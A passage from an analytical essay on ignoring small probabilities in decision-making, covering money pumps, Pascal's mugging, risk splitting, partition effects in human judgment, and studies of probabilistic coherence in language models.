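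An agent who looks ahead might refuse on principle to pay for anything she could keep for free. In the original pump, she would then turn down the first offer, take the swap and avoid the loss. The dealer can get round this by starting her with the mixture containing A and offering the mixture containing B at two prices: half a cent if he will later offer to swap B for A, and a full cent if he won't. She foresees that she would accept the swap, so the cheaper option would leave her with what she already has, less half a cent. She therefore pays the full cent. This doesn't break her principle, because she didn't have B to begin with, but she has paid twice as much as she needed to.

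A broader ban on paying more than necessary for any plan would prevent this. The dealer could respond by slightly changing the probabilities in the mixture he sells, so that it no longer matches anything she could have had for less. Kosonen adds that the ban is hard to justify by the agent's own preferences. In the original pump, it forbids her to pay the cent but leads her to the mixture containing A, which she ranks even lower than paying.

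### A money pump with nobody to run it

Agents with unbounded utilities face money pumps even if they don't ignore small probabilities. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. A stranger in another city offers her $100 plus a ticket to a separate but identical game in exchange for hers. The journey costs $50, so Lin expects to come out $50 ahead and sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

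The same would have happened whatever the stranger's ticket had won, because the prize is always finite. Lin would have stayed home if she had foreseen this, but Russell and Isaacs have a variant in which she pays $50 to avoid a free meeting because she foresees what she would do after learning the result of her own game. So a critic with an unbounded utility scale can't claim that only people who discount are vulnerable to money pumps. But Lin's problem requires a game with infinitely many possible prizes, while the discounter's arises with three ordinary sums of money. Someone who used stochastic discounting would avoid Lin's problem, because she would put a finite value on her ticket and could be glad to exchange it for a large enough prize.

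Gustafsson replies that the argument is aimed at the structure of the agent's preferences, so it doesn't matter if she would lose only a cent or if the dealer doesn't exist. A defender might say that she never really had the option of refusing both trades, because she knew she would accept the second. Kosonen answers that her own preferences ruled this option out, and the argument is aimed at those preferences.

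Some philosophers reject any requirement of consistency over time. They compare a person's earlier and later selves to two players in a game who each choose sensibly but do badly together. Gustafsson objects that such players do badly because they want different things, whereas the agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout. Rejecting the requirement would also remove one of the main reasons for accepting expected utility theory in ordinary cases, as Russell and Isaacs point out about a similar argument.

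In practice, the agent would lose little money to Kosonen's pump, and how much she loses depends heavily on her threshold. The most she will pay is roughly the value of the extra chance of a dollar. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the dealer would have to raise the dollar prizes to a little over $100 before she would pay him a cent. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, he would have to raise them to about $20 trillion.

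Kosonen discusses another pump that could cost the agent far more, but Kosonen finds it less worrying because the agent gets something for her money. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the agent has exactly that chance of winning $1 million. Under stochastic discounting, that chance is worth $10,000 to her. If there is a one-in-a-million risk that the organisers will cancel the draw, her chance of winning falls just below the threshold and becomes worthless to her. She would pay almost $10,000 to remove that risk. Reducing the weight of probabilities just above the threshold, as Monton suggests, would lower the price without removing the problem.

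The lock-in can happen without a dealer. People often agree in advance to do something if an unlikely event occurs, for example when they guarantee a relative's loan or promise to cover a partner's debts. Someone who ignores small probabilities may sign such an agreement for almost no payment, even if she would refuse to take on the debt once the event had happened.

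## Spreading a risk over many choices or many people

An adviser who can't hide a danger inside one choice can spread it over several. Tail discounting and stochastic discounting resist splitting because they look at all the outcomes of an option together, but they still assess one choice at a time. If an agent risks a harm with probability p on each of n independent occasions, the chance that it happens at least once is

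1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that she escapes every time.

Suppose a factory worker can save ten seconds by reaching past the guard of a machine without switching it off, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing a hand each time. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, she ignores that chance under naive, tail and stochastic discounting, so she reaches. If she does this fifty times a day, 250 days a year, she reaches 100,000 times in eight years. Her chance of losing a hand in that time is 99.3 per cent, and the most she can save is about 278 hours.

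Someone who maximises expected utility doesn't need to know how long the series will be. Saving ten seconds is worth a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing a hand only if the hand is worth less than 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. She values her hand more than that, so she switches the machine off the first time and every time after that.

The adviser can use the same arithmetic deliberately. With a threshold of 0.001, he can make an agent ignore a 0.4 chance of disaster by spreading it equally over 511 independent choices, since the chance in each is then just below the threshold. Tail discounting doesn't prevent this, although it does stop him from hiding the same danger by splitting it into 401 outcomes of a single choice.

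The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that it is irrational to neglect small probabilities, because someone who does will accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Lowering the threshold for neglect doesn't solve this in principle, because some probabilities will still fall below it, and repeating such a risk enough times will bring the total probability of harm as close to certainty as one likes. The agent will accept these risks however severe the harm is, because it ignores any harm whose probability is below the threshold.

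A very low threshold can protect a person from her own repeated choices without protecting a large population. The harm becomes more likely than not after roughly 0.69/p repetitions. For a risk just below Buffon's threshold, that is about 6,900, which the factory worker reaches in seven months. For a risk just below Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, it is about 1.4 quadrillion. Someone who took such a risk every second for eighty years would have a total chance of harm of only about 1 in 800,000, so Monton could fairly say that nobody lives long enough for the objection to matter. But if eight billion people did the same, the harm would happen about 10,000 times.

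### Which choices belong together

Nicholas Smith (2016) and Monton (2019) gave a more general reply. As Kosonen reports it, they argue that an agent must evaluate relevantly similar choices together, and must not ignore a possibility whose total probability across those choices is above the threshold. The factory worker should therefore consider all 100,000 reaches. Their total risk is far above 1 in 10,000, so she counts the danger at its true probability each time and leaves the guard alone.

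This gives the right answer for the worker, but it makes her decision depend sharply on how many times she will reach past the guard. Two reaches carry a total risk just under 1 in 10,000, and three carry about 1.5 in 10,000. A visitor who will reach past the guard twice may therefore ignore the danger, while one who will do it three times must count it from the first reach.

It also matters whether the worker counts all the choices she will face or only the risks she will take. Suppose she sees that the series is too dangerous and decides to stop. If she counts only the risks she expects to take, this morning's reach would be the last. A single reach is below the threshold, so she may as well make it before stopping, and she can reason the same way tomorrow. To avoid this, she has to bind herself to a policy, and Kosonen notes that Smith and Monton do assume that rational agents can commit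 themselves to future choices. But an agent who both ignores small probabilities and always keeps to her plans can end up holding on to a gamble with about an even chance of ruin, even when she could give it up for free, as in the money pump with the million-dollar loss.

Adding up the risks of similar choices requires someone to decide which choices are similar. An employer who wants the worker to ignore the danger could move her to a different machine every day, so that one day she risks a hand, the next an eye, and the next her hearing. If she adds up the risk of each kind of injury separately, and there are enough kinds, no total reaches the threshold, even though she is almost certain to be injured eventually. She could group them all as risks of serious injury, but then she needs a reason to leave out the drive to work. If she groups every small risk she will ever take, there may be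 almost nothing she can ignore.

A mugger would prefer the broad grouping. Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being paid is a fifth of Monton's threshold. If the same man comes back every day, Pascal's total chance of being paid doesn't grow, because the man either has the powers or doesn't. Kosonen makes the same point about a vast number of people who all face one mugger, since their chances of being paid aren't independent. The mugger would do better to send colleagues who each claim a different source of magic. If six of them each have an independent 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of telling the truth, the total is above Monton's threshold. If Pascal treats their offers as similar choices, he is no longer allowed to ignore any of them. Each offer then has an expected value of 100 happy days again, so he pays the first man who asks.

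Another proposal fixes the length of the series in advance. Kaj Sotala suggested on the forum LessWrong in 2015 that the threshold should depend on how often chances of the relevant kind arise in a lifetime. The simplest method is to choose a total risk that a person may ignore over her lifetime and divide it by the number of such chances she expects. If the factory worker allows herself a lifetime total of 1 in 10,000 and expects 100,000 reaches, her threshold for each reach is 1 in a billion, which is low enough that she counts the danger. This seems sensible for a routine risk that mainly affects the person taking it.

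Judging a risk together with the similar risks a person will take later works less well when the risk falls on someone else. A driver on the last trip of his life could ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, while a young driver with 50,000 similar trips ahead could not, even though the pedestrian is in the same danger.

Counting occasions also gives the mugger an easier method than sending colleagues. If Pascal uses Monton's figure as his lifetime total and expects six such offers, his threshold for each is 1 in 12 quadrillion, which is below the 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of magic. The mugger can create this expectation alone by promising to return five times, even though his visits don't make his powers more likely. A defender can block this by using the combined probability of success instead of the number of offers, but independent colleagues can still exploit Pascal. Pascal's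 payment illustrates the fanatical side of Cibinel's dilemma.

An agent who judges her choices as a series might also ask whether she needs a threshold at all. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that when we consider the larger series our decisions belong to, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value consistently. This is persuasive for the factory worker, whose series is long enough that the losses are almost certain to occur. It is less persuasive for the mugging, because a lifetime of accepting such offers would almost certainly bring nothing, and a person could prefer to refuse them all without being unusually risk-averse. The argument therefore counts more strongly against Buffon's threshold than against Monton's.

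### Better for everyone and worse overall

A person who ignores a risk may also be one of many exposed to it at once. In Kosonen's Celebratory Gunfire case, someone shoots into the air during a celebration in a crowded area. Everyone feels a few seconds of excitement. Each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit someone.

Suppose a crowd has 50,000 people, each with a 1 in 62,500 chance of being hit. A single bullet hits at most one of them, so the individual chances add up to a 0.8 chance that someone is hit. Suppose also that the excitement gives each person 0.01 units of utility and that an injury lowers the victim's utility by 100,000 units.

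| Method | Value for each person | Value for the whole crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −1.59 | −79,500 |
| Ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | −79,500 |

With expected utility, the total for the crowd is the sum of the values for its members, so shooting is bad for each of them and bad overall. Under the threshold rule, each person ignores the bullet and counts only the excitement, but someone who considers the whole crowd can't ignore the bullet, because the probability of an injury is 0.8.

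Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that fails here, holds that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for some, it is better overall. ("Ex ante" means judged before anyone knows how things will turn out.) Under the threshold rule, shooting is better for everyone in the crowd, so the principle implies that the man should shoot. Kosonen concludes that anyone who ignores small probabilities must give up Ex Ante Pareto to avoid allowing arbitrarily severe harms for almost no benefit.

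Giving up the principle saves the shooter from the wrong conclusion, but only if he considers the crowd as a whole. He could instead ask each person's permission. If all 50,000 people use the threshold, each has a reason to agree, and he can truthfully say that nobody objected. On the usual view that people may accept risks on their own behalf, he may then shoot for a few seconds of excitement, even though someone is four times as likely to be injured as not. The shooter might also list "Ann is hit", "Bob is hit" and so on as separate outcomes, each below the threshold, and so ignore them all. Tail discounting would prevent this, because those outcomes lie together at the bad end of his ranking, but it wouldn't stop the members of the crowd from agreeing.

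If a rule ignores tiny probabilities, the number of people alone can determine whether a prospect is better overall. Kosonen (2021) uses this in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* to answer Jacob Nebel's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. One step in Nebel's argument is that if a prospect is better for each of n people and better overall, adding another person for whom it is also better can't make it worse overall.

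Kosonen tests this step with a series of couples, each planning to have a child. Each couple can either have a child who will certainly have a mediocre life, or take a gamble that gives a small chance of a child with a wonderful life and otherwise no child. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and the chance of a wonderful life is 0.0001. Each couple should choose the certain life for the child's sake. If ten couples take the gamble, the chance of at least one wonderful life is just under the threshold, so the certain lives are also better overall. With eleven couples, the chance is about 0.0011, which is above the threshold. If a non-negligible chance of a wonderful life is better than any number of mediocre lives, as some opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion believe, the gamble is now better overall, although it is still worse for each child.

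Kosonen treats this as a way to resist Nebel's argument, but she also counts the gap between what is good for individuals and what is best overall as a drawback of ignoring small probabilities. The drawback seems more serious for the crowd than for the couples, because parents may have a special reason to put their own child first, whereas the man with the gun has no comparable reason to consider the people around him one at a time.

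In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit listed ignoring small chances among five mistakes in what he called moral mathematics. He allowed that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it affects very many people or when we take it very many times. Those exceptions cover the crowd and the factory worker. He also wrote, in a passage Kosonen quotes, "When the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored." A defender of the threshold can't accept that exception, because the mugger can make the stakes as high as he likes.

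In medicine, the number of deaths can depend heavily on whether one person or a whole group applies the threshold. Barrington's clinician was indifferent between the ordinary vaccine and the deadlier pink one, because she ignored the risks of both. If every clinician in a country of 300 million people reasons as she does and uses the pink vaccine, which kills 1 patient in a million, about 300 patients will die, compared with about three if they use the ordinary one. A health ministry that applied the same threshold to the whole programme would count the deaths and choose the ordinary vaccine.

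A collective view can also be too coarse. Simon Caney argues that a high probability of violating many people's rights can be as impermissible as a certainty. In reply, Mintz-Woo discusses driving, which kills tens of thousands of people a year in the United States although any one driver is unlikely to kill anybody. He objects that if we judge only the whole practice, we can't distinguish one in which each act adds a minute risk from one in which each act adds much more, and we also miss the small benefits of each act. A collective threshold can meet this objection if people use the total only to decide whether to count a risk, and then weigh each act by its own probability. But then the choice between trips depends entirely on the expected-utility calculation, and the threshold only determines whether to allow that calculation.

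### One donor or all the donors

People can also fail to prevent a disaster when each of them ignores her own tiny chance of preventing it. In Kosonen's Asteroid case, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has a tiny chance of success, and using it has a small downside. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If all the operators try, they have a 99.3 per cent chance of saving the Earth. But if each operator applies Buffon's threshold to her own system alone, she sees a downside and no benefit, so nobody tries.

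Parfit called such cases Each-We Dilemmas. In these cases, if each person does better by a theory's standards, together they do worse by those same standards. The operators all want to save the Earth and all accept the same theory, whereas people in a prisoner's dilemma are often selfish.

Kosonen considers a repair called Collective Difference-Making, under which an agent must consider other people's choices and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. In the first version, the agents lower their thresholds until the dilemma disappears. In the second, they add up the chances across everybody's choices and stop ignoring them once the total is large enough. The second version extends Smith and Monton's reply from one person's choices to many people's.

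She applies this to a donor with $10,000 who could either save about 2.5 lives by giving to the Against Malaria Foundation or slightly reduce the risk of human extinction. The table compares her estimates with the thresholds of Buffon (1 in 10,000), Condorcet (1 in 144,768) and Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion).

| Donation | Reduction in extinction risk | Thresholds it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | None |
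| $10,000 for preventing pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | Monton's |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | Monton's |
| $1 billion for AI safety | At least 1 in 100,000 | Condorcet's and Monton's |

A donor who uses Condorcet's threshold and considers only her own $10,000 will ignore all three ways of reducing the risk and give to the malaria charity. If she sees herself as one of 100,000 donors who together give a billion dollars to AI safety, their combined chance of making a difference is high enough to count. Under Monton's threshold, her own gift is enough for pandemics or AI safety, and seventeen donors together would be enough for asteroid detection. Under Buffon's threshold, even the billion dollars may be too little.

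Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, the view that what matters most morally is the far future. Part of her case is that if the donors should consider their collective chance, it is large enough to count, and if they shouldn't, the threshold rule leads to disasters like the asteroid and is implausible. This argument is strong against anyone who uses the rule to dismiss the work of many donors as pointless, but weaker against someone who uses Buffon's threshold and doubts that the donors' combined chance is much higher than 1 in 100,000.

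A donor also needs a reason to care about the group's chance. She controls only her own $10,000, which reduces the risk by 1 in 10 billion whatever the others do. Kosonen discusses Julia Nefsky's idea that an act can help bring about a result without affecting whether it happens. Another possible reason comes from evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. If the donor is very similar to the others, her giving is evidence that they will give too. This is plausible for close copies of a single decision-maker, but much less so for strangers with different habits and thresholds.

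It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether to include children, animals, AI systems and intelligent aliens, and she varies the asteroid case so that each of many planets has its own asteroid and a single defence system. If the operators ignore other planets, none of them presses the button, and every planet is hit. If they include other planets, an operator on Earth has to know how many distant civilisations face the same choice before she can make hers, although she can't affect any of them. Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar difficulty for views that resist tiny chances of enormous value, because what someone should do now can then depend on events in remote regions of space and time.

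A fundraiser can exploit this ambiguity without resolving it. He can describe the donor as one of 100,000 people working together, while a rival describes her donation as a separate gift that will almost certainly achieve nothing. If her rule doesn't specify which group she belongs to, she may change her mind even though both descriptions of the donation are accurate.

### How the law treats splitting

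When regulators set a numerical limit, some people divide things to stay below it. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer with $18,000 could try to avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000. The regulations therefore require a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and add up to more than $10,000 in one business day. A separate provision makes it a crime to structure transactions to evade the report, even if the customer spreads them over several days or banks.

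So the law uses two tests of relatedness, one based on the person and the day and the other on the purpose of the split. An agent with a threshold could adopt the second test and refuse to ignore a risk that someone has deliberately divided. That would protect her from the adviser with his 511 instalments, if she could discover his purpose. It wouldn't help the factory worker, the clinicians or the operators of the defence systems, because none of them is dividing a risk to evade anything.

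The first test would catch the worker if the period were long enough. But while a bank that groups too many transactions together only files an unnecessary report, an agent who groups too many choices together has to take seriously possibilities that she adopted the threshold to ignore. Pascal would do this if he added up the promises of six unrelated muggers.

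## How the wording of a possibility changes its judged probability

An adviser who splits a danger, or spreads it over many choices, changes which probabilities the agent compares with her threshold t, but not the underlying probabilities. A real agent, however, usually has to judge how likely something is, often from somebody else's description, and the description can change her judgment. She may then compare the wrong number with t even if her rule groups outcomes sensibly.

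### Judging a whole and judging its parts

To explain this effect, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. "An accidental death" covers the same cases as "a death from a car crash, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people tend to judge the second description likelier. Tversky and Koehler call listing the cases in this way "unpacking". A natural explanation is that the list reminds people of cases they would otherwise overlook.

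Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which reflects the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking A increases s(A), which raises A's share, while unpacking B lowers A's share. When a person judges only two descriptions that cover everything, the two shares add up to one. When she judges three or more possibilities one at a time, she compares each with a single brief description of all the rest. That description gets too little support, so her answers add up to more than one.

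An experiment on the 2020 American presidential election shows how far such judgments can depart from one. Shortly before the vote, Huang and colleagues asked 1,451 Americans to give 78 probabilities each, on a scale from 0 to 100, that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states. Some questions were about one state, such as whether Biden would win Ohio, and others combined two. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) took the answers of 553 of these people and put the same questions to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.

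| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between 1 and the total for both candidates in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap between 1 and the total for all four combined results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Judgments that made "A and B" likelier than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Judgments that made "A or B" less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

A total can fall short of 1 by at most 1, so an average gap of 1.25 means that many people gave the four combined results a total above 2. Support theory predicts this pattern for more than two possibilities. The other human results fit the theory less well. The probabilities for two candidates should add up to about 1, but people's totals were off by 0.25 on average, although some of that may be scatter in both directions. The theory also doesn't explain why "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" should seem less likely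 than "Biden wins Ohio". An adviser who wants to inflate a danger therefore can't rely on joining its parts with "or" in a single question. He would do better to ask about each part separately and add the answers.

### A pull towards equal shares

The number of possibilities on a list can also affect the judgments. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards equal shares for all the events they are asked about. They suggest that a typical person starts by giving each of K events a probability of 1/K, and then adjusts too little for what she knows. This starting point is called the ignorance prior, and the resulting bias is partition dependence. For example, someone who considers "disaster" and "no disaster" starts with one half for disaster, but she starts with five sixths if the list splits disaster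 into five kinds.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's answers depended on the partition even when they could give a range with a lower and an upper probability. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a later replication of a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, also supports partition dependence but finds it "more nuanced and context-dependent than expected". An adviser can therefore expect a longer list to have some effect but can't be sure how large.

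A related effect appears in choices between gambles. Regret theory holds that people compare what each option would give them in the same state, so their choices should depend on which outcomes appear side by side. Earlier experiments seemed to confirm this, but Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, point out that those experiments had not controlled for the number of states in which a person could receive each outcome. They tested the two influences separately and concluded that the earlier results were largely due to splitting outcomes across more states.

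Suppose a gamble pays a prize on tickets 1 to 20 out of 100. A table could show those tickets in one column, or show tickets 1 to 10 and 11 to 20 in two columns with the same prize. The chance of winning is 20 per cent either way, but someone subject to an event-splitting effect gives the prize more weight when it appears twice. Splitting an outcome can have the opposite effect on an agent who uses naive discounting, by leading the agent to ignore it.

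### Five routes to one disaster

A model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* combines the evidence for an event with the pull towards equal shares. In a simple version, where w is the weight a person gives to equal shares and e is the probability that the evidence supports,

judged probability = (1 − w) × e + w × 1/K

Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.001 must decide whether to keep a chemical plant open for another year. A safe year is worth 500 units, a disaster costs 1,000,000, and closing the plant is worth 0. The evidence supports a 0.0003 chance of disaster, and she gives equal shares a weight of only 0.001. If she considers just "a disaster" and "no disaster", her judged probability of disaster is

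0.999 × 0.0003 + 0.001 × 1/2 ≈ 0.0008

A neighbour who wants the plant closed now asks her to consider a fire, an explosion, a toxic leak, a flood and an act of sabotage separately. Suppose that these cover every kind of disaster, do not overlap and would be equally bad. With "no disaster", the list has six cells, five of them dangerous, so the total becomes

0.999 × 0.0003 + 0.001 × 5/6 ≈ 0.00113

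The total is now above her threshold, even though the neighbour hasn't given her any evidence that the plant is less safe than she thought. The table shows each rule's score for keeping the plant open.

| Rule | "A disaster" (0.0008) | Five routes (0.00113 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting, with each route separate | 500 | 500 |
| Naive discounting, after adding equally bad routes | 500 | −634 |
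| Stochastic discounting | 500 | −634 |
| Tail discounting | 500 | 367 |
| Expected utility | −300 | −634 |

If she compares each of the five routes with the threshold separately, she ignores them all, because she judges each to have a probability of only about 0.00023. With a threshold of 0.0005, listing the routes would even make her ignore a danger she had been counting, since 0.0008 is above that threshold and each route is below it. If she adds the routes' probabilities first, the list instead makes her close the plant. An adviser therefore needs to know whether her rule adds the probabilities before it applies the threshold. Tail discounting also adds them, but it leaves out most of the danger, so she keeps the plant open.

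Expected utility theory doesn't stop the list from changing her judged probability either. The score falls by about 333 units, which could reverse a closer decision. But this drop is proportional to the change in her judged probability, while under stochastic discounting the same change lowers the score by more than 1,100 units.

The plant's owner can use the same bias. If he replaces "no disaster" with nine ways the year could pass safely, the single disaster cell's equal share is only a tenth, and its judged probability falls to about 0.0004. Support theory also predicts that unpacking the alternative makes a possibility seem less likely. But however many routes the neighbour lists, the total in this model can't rise above 0.0013, so he can lift a danger over the threshold only if it was already close to it.

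The bias could matter much more for the extraordinary promises that the threshold is meant to exclude. Suppose Pascal thinks the evidence supports a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will pay, but he also gives equal shares a weight of one in a trillion. If he considers only "he pays" and "he doesn't", his judged probability is about 1 in 2 trillion, which is a thousand times Monton's threshold. The mugger doesn't need to list more possibilities. The model may well fail at such extremes, and people do dismiss absurd claims outright. But it shows that a very low threshold requires an agent whose judgments are almost completely free of this bias.

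### Whether language models' probabilities add up

An AI agent that applied a threshold to its own stated probabilities would have the same problem if those probabilities changed with the wording. Older results suggested that they do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes 2024 tests in which Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 about logically related events. GPT-4's answers systematically broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors.

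In the election experiment, GPT-5's totals were almost perfect, but the model could see its seven most recent answers, which may have helped keep later answers consistent with earlier ones. This matters because users often ask about one event at a time. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), language-model forecasters treat each event independently, and incoherence among related forecasts is "the rule rather than the exception".

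Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the effect of asking about outcomes separately. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they gave fifteen models the stock's last sixty daily returns and asked 14 related questions about how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They then calculated the guaranteed profit per unit staked that someone could make by betting against a model's answers, which is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. A bettor could buy the two separate bets, sell the combined one, and make money whatever happened.

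The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared, which supports the idea that GPT-5 benefited from seeing its earlier answers.

Irrelevant remarks had the opposite effect. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to the questions, for instance that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and the worst increased its incoherence about tenfold. In one of the most disruptive notes, someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent.

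Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared a whole with its parts directly by asking two models separately whether each of three labels applied to a short text. Each of the 160 texts fitted exactly one label, so the three probabilities should have added up to 1. For Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of text, they added up to 1.14 on average, as support theory would predict for people. The probabilities that the language model Qwen3.8-27B gave to answering "yes" added up to only 0.71.

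Neither model showed the unpacking effect. Asking whether one of two named labels applied was equivalent to asking whether the third did not, but both models gave a slightly lower probability when the question named the two labels. Jev's probability for the two labels together was also 0.137 below the sum of its separate answers for each. An adviser could therefore get a higher estimate of a danger from Jev by asking about each route separately and adding the answers, as he could with people.

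Merging possibilities can lower their judged probability even more in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, asked one such model where a guitar was in relation to a dog. The model gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98, but gave only 0.31 to an option that combined "upper left" with "bottom right". Across 3,427 merged options, the smallest model they tested gave a merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of its parts, and the largest gave it 5.4 points less. In 31 per cent of cases, the smallest model gave the merged option at least 5 points less than its most likely part alone.

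Merging two dangers can push the pair below a threshold that one of them passes alone, which reverses the usual effect of bundling. Ordinary training on correct answers raised the smallest model's accuracy from 60.8 to 66.6 per cent but didn't help with this inconsistency, and merged options still received 12.3 points too little. Noh and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by more than half by training the model on regrouped versions of the same questions.

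Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, found similar failures in 21 openly released decision models by rewording, negating and merging questions. The share of answers that passed the consistency tests ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 per cent across the models. The models did worst on pairs made up of a question and its negation, whose probabilities of "yes" should add up to one. But consistency alone is a poor guide to quality, because a program that ignored the question and gave every listed answer the same probability scored 89.4.

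The strongest recent language models are more consistent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared seven models' direct answers with the answers implied by their judgments about a hidden cause. For example, a model estimated the probability of a claim, then the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was careless. The direct and implied answers differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3's inconsistencies mostly varied with the wording, so averaging over several wordings should reduce them. But many of Gemini 3.8 Flash's inconsistencies were the same in all three wordings.

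An average error of one or two percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is more than a hundred times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Andrews and Sarkar's guaranteed profit can also be compared with this threshold, because making a set of answers coherent requires changing at least one of them by at least that profit. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of their fifteen models, the profit averages about twenty times Buffon's threshold. Errors may be smaller for very unlikely events, but these experiments provide little evidence about those. Potash limited his questions to events with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and Andrews and Sarkar asked about ranges of stock returns that were also far from rare.

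Jev has a simpler problem with small probabilities. It reports them to two decimal places, and all 4,320 of its yes-or-no answers in Li and colleagues' study lay between 0.01 and 0.99. If it never goes lower, no outcome would fall below Buffon's, Condorcet's or Monton's threshold, so an agent that relied on Jev could not ignore any. Jev would give a probability of at least 1 per cent that a mugger would keep his promise, and its answers would add up to at least 5 per cent if it were asked separately about five ways he might do so.

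An adviser can also try different descriptions until one gives the result he wants, without needing a theory of how a particular model responds to wording. Li and colleagues' 3,360 requests to Jev cost less than eight cents. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95 per cent of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so a description that works once will usually work again.

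## Alternatives to a probability threshold, and limits that bind every rule

An adviser who can change an agent's probabilities by rewording a question gains most when a small change moves a possibility across a threshold. The agent could instead ignore a possibility because her evidence about it is too vague, because it would take a lot of explaining if it happened, or because it is outlandish. Or she could ignore nothing and cap utility. The adviser can try splitting, bundling and rewording against each of these proposals too.

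### When the evidence is too coarse

A probability can be small because of chance in a process we understand, or because we're unsure how the process works. Rethink Priorities illustrates the difference with roulette. At a well-run casino, a player knows that the wheel stops on red 18 times in 38, a chance of 0.474. At an unfamiliar casino, she might think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or to always stop on black. Her probability of red is then 0.237, but part of her uncertainty is now about the wheel itself. Pascal's doubt about the mugger is of this second kind, because he doesn't know how the world would have to work for the mugger's promise to come true.

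Under epistemic rounding down, an agent may treat a probability as zero when her evidence can't distinguish it from zero. Evidence can't separate probabilities that are too similar. Weather forecasters, for example, may be able to tell a 0.1 chance of rain from a 0.3 chance, but not 0.11 from 0.12. The cutoff then depends on the agent's evidence instead of a figure such as Buffon's, although she still has to decide how much vagueness is enough to justify rounding down. The proposal doesn't require her to round down, and Rethink Priorities leaves open whether anyone should ignore a small chance that is known exactly.

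Splitting a danger with coin flips doesn't work against this rule. Suppose a harm has a 0.4 chance of happening and someone then flips a coin fifty times. The probability of the harm occurring with any particular sequence of flips is about 1 in 2.8 quadrillion, but the agent knows that figure as well as she knows the 0.4, so she has no reason to round it down.

The adviser does better if he splits the danger into parts whose individual probabilities the evidence doesn't settle. Suppose accident records firmly support a 0.004 chance of disaster at a chemical plant, and he lists forty possible causes. The records show only that each cause has a probability between 0 and 0.001. If the agent considers the causes one at a time, she may round them all down to zero and so ignore a danger for which she has excellent evidence.

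The agent can prevent this by picking one complete set of probabilities from those that her evidence allows, and acting on it. Rethink Priorities uses this idea, which comes from the philosopher Sarah Moss, to defend the proposal. In every such set the probabilities of the forty causes add up to 0.004, so she can't ignore them all. This seems the right way to apply the rule. But she could still assign 0.001 to each of the four mildest causes and zero to the rest, so an adviser who influences her choice of set can make the disaster look less serious than it is.

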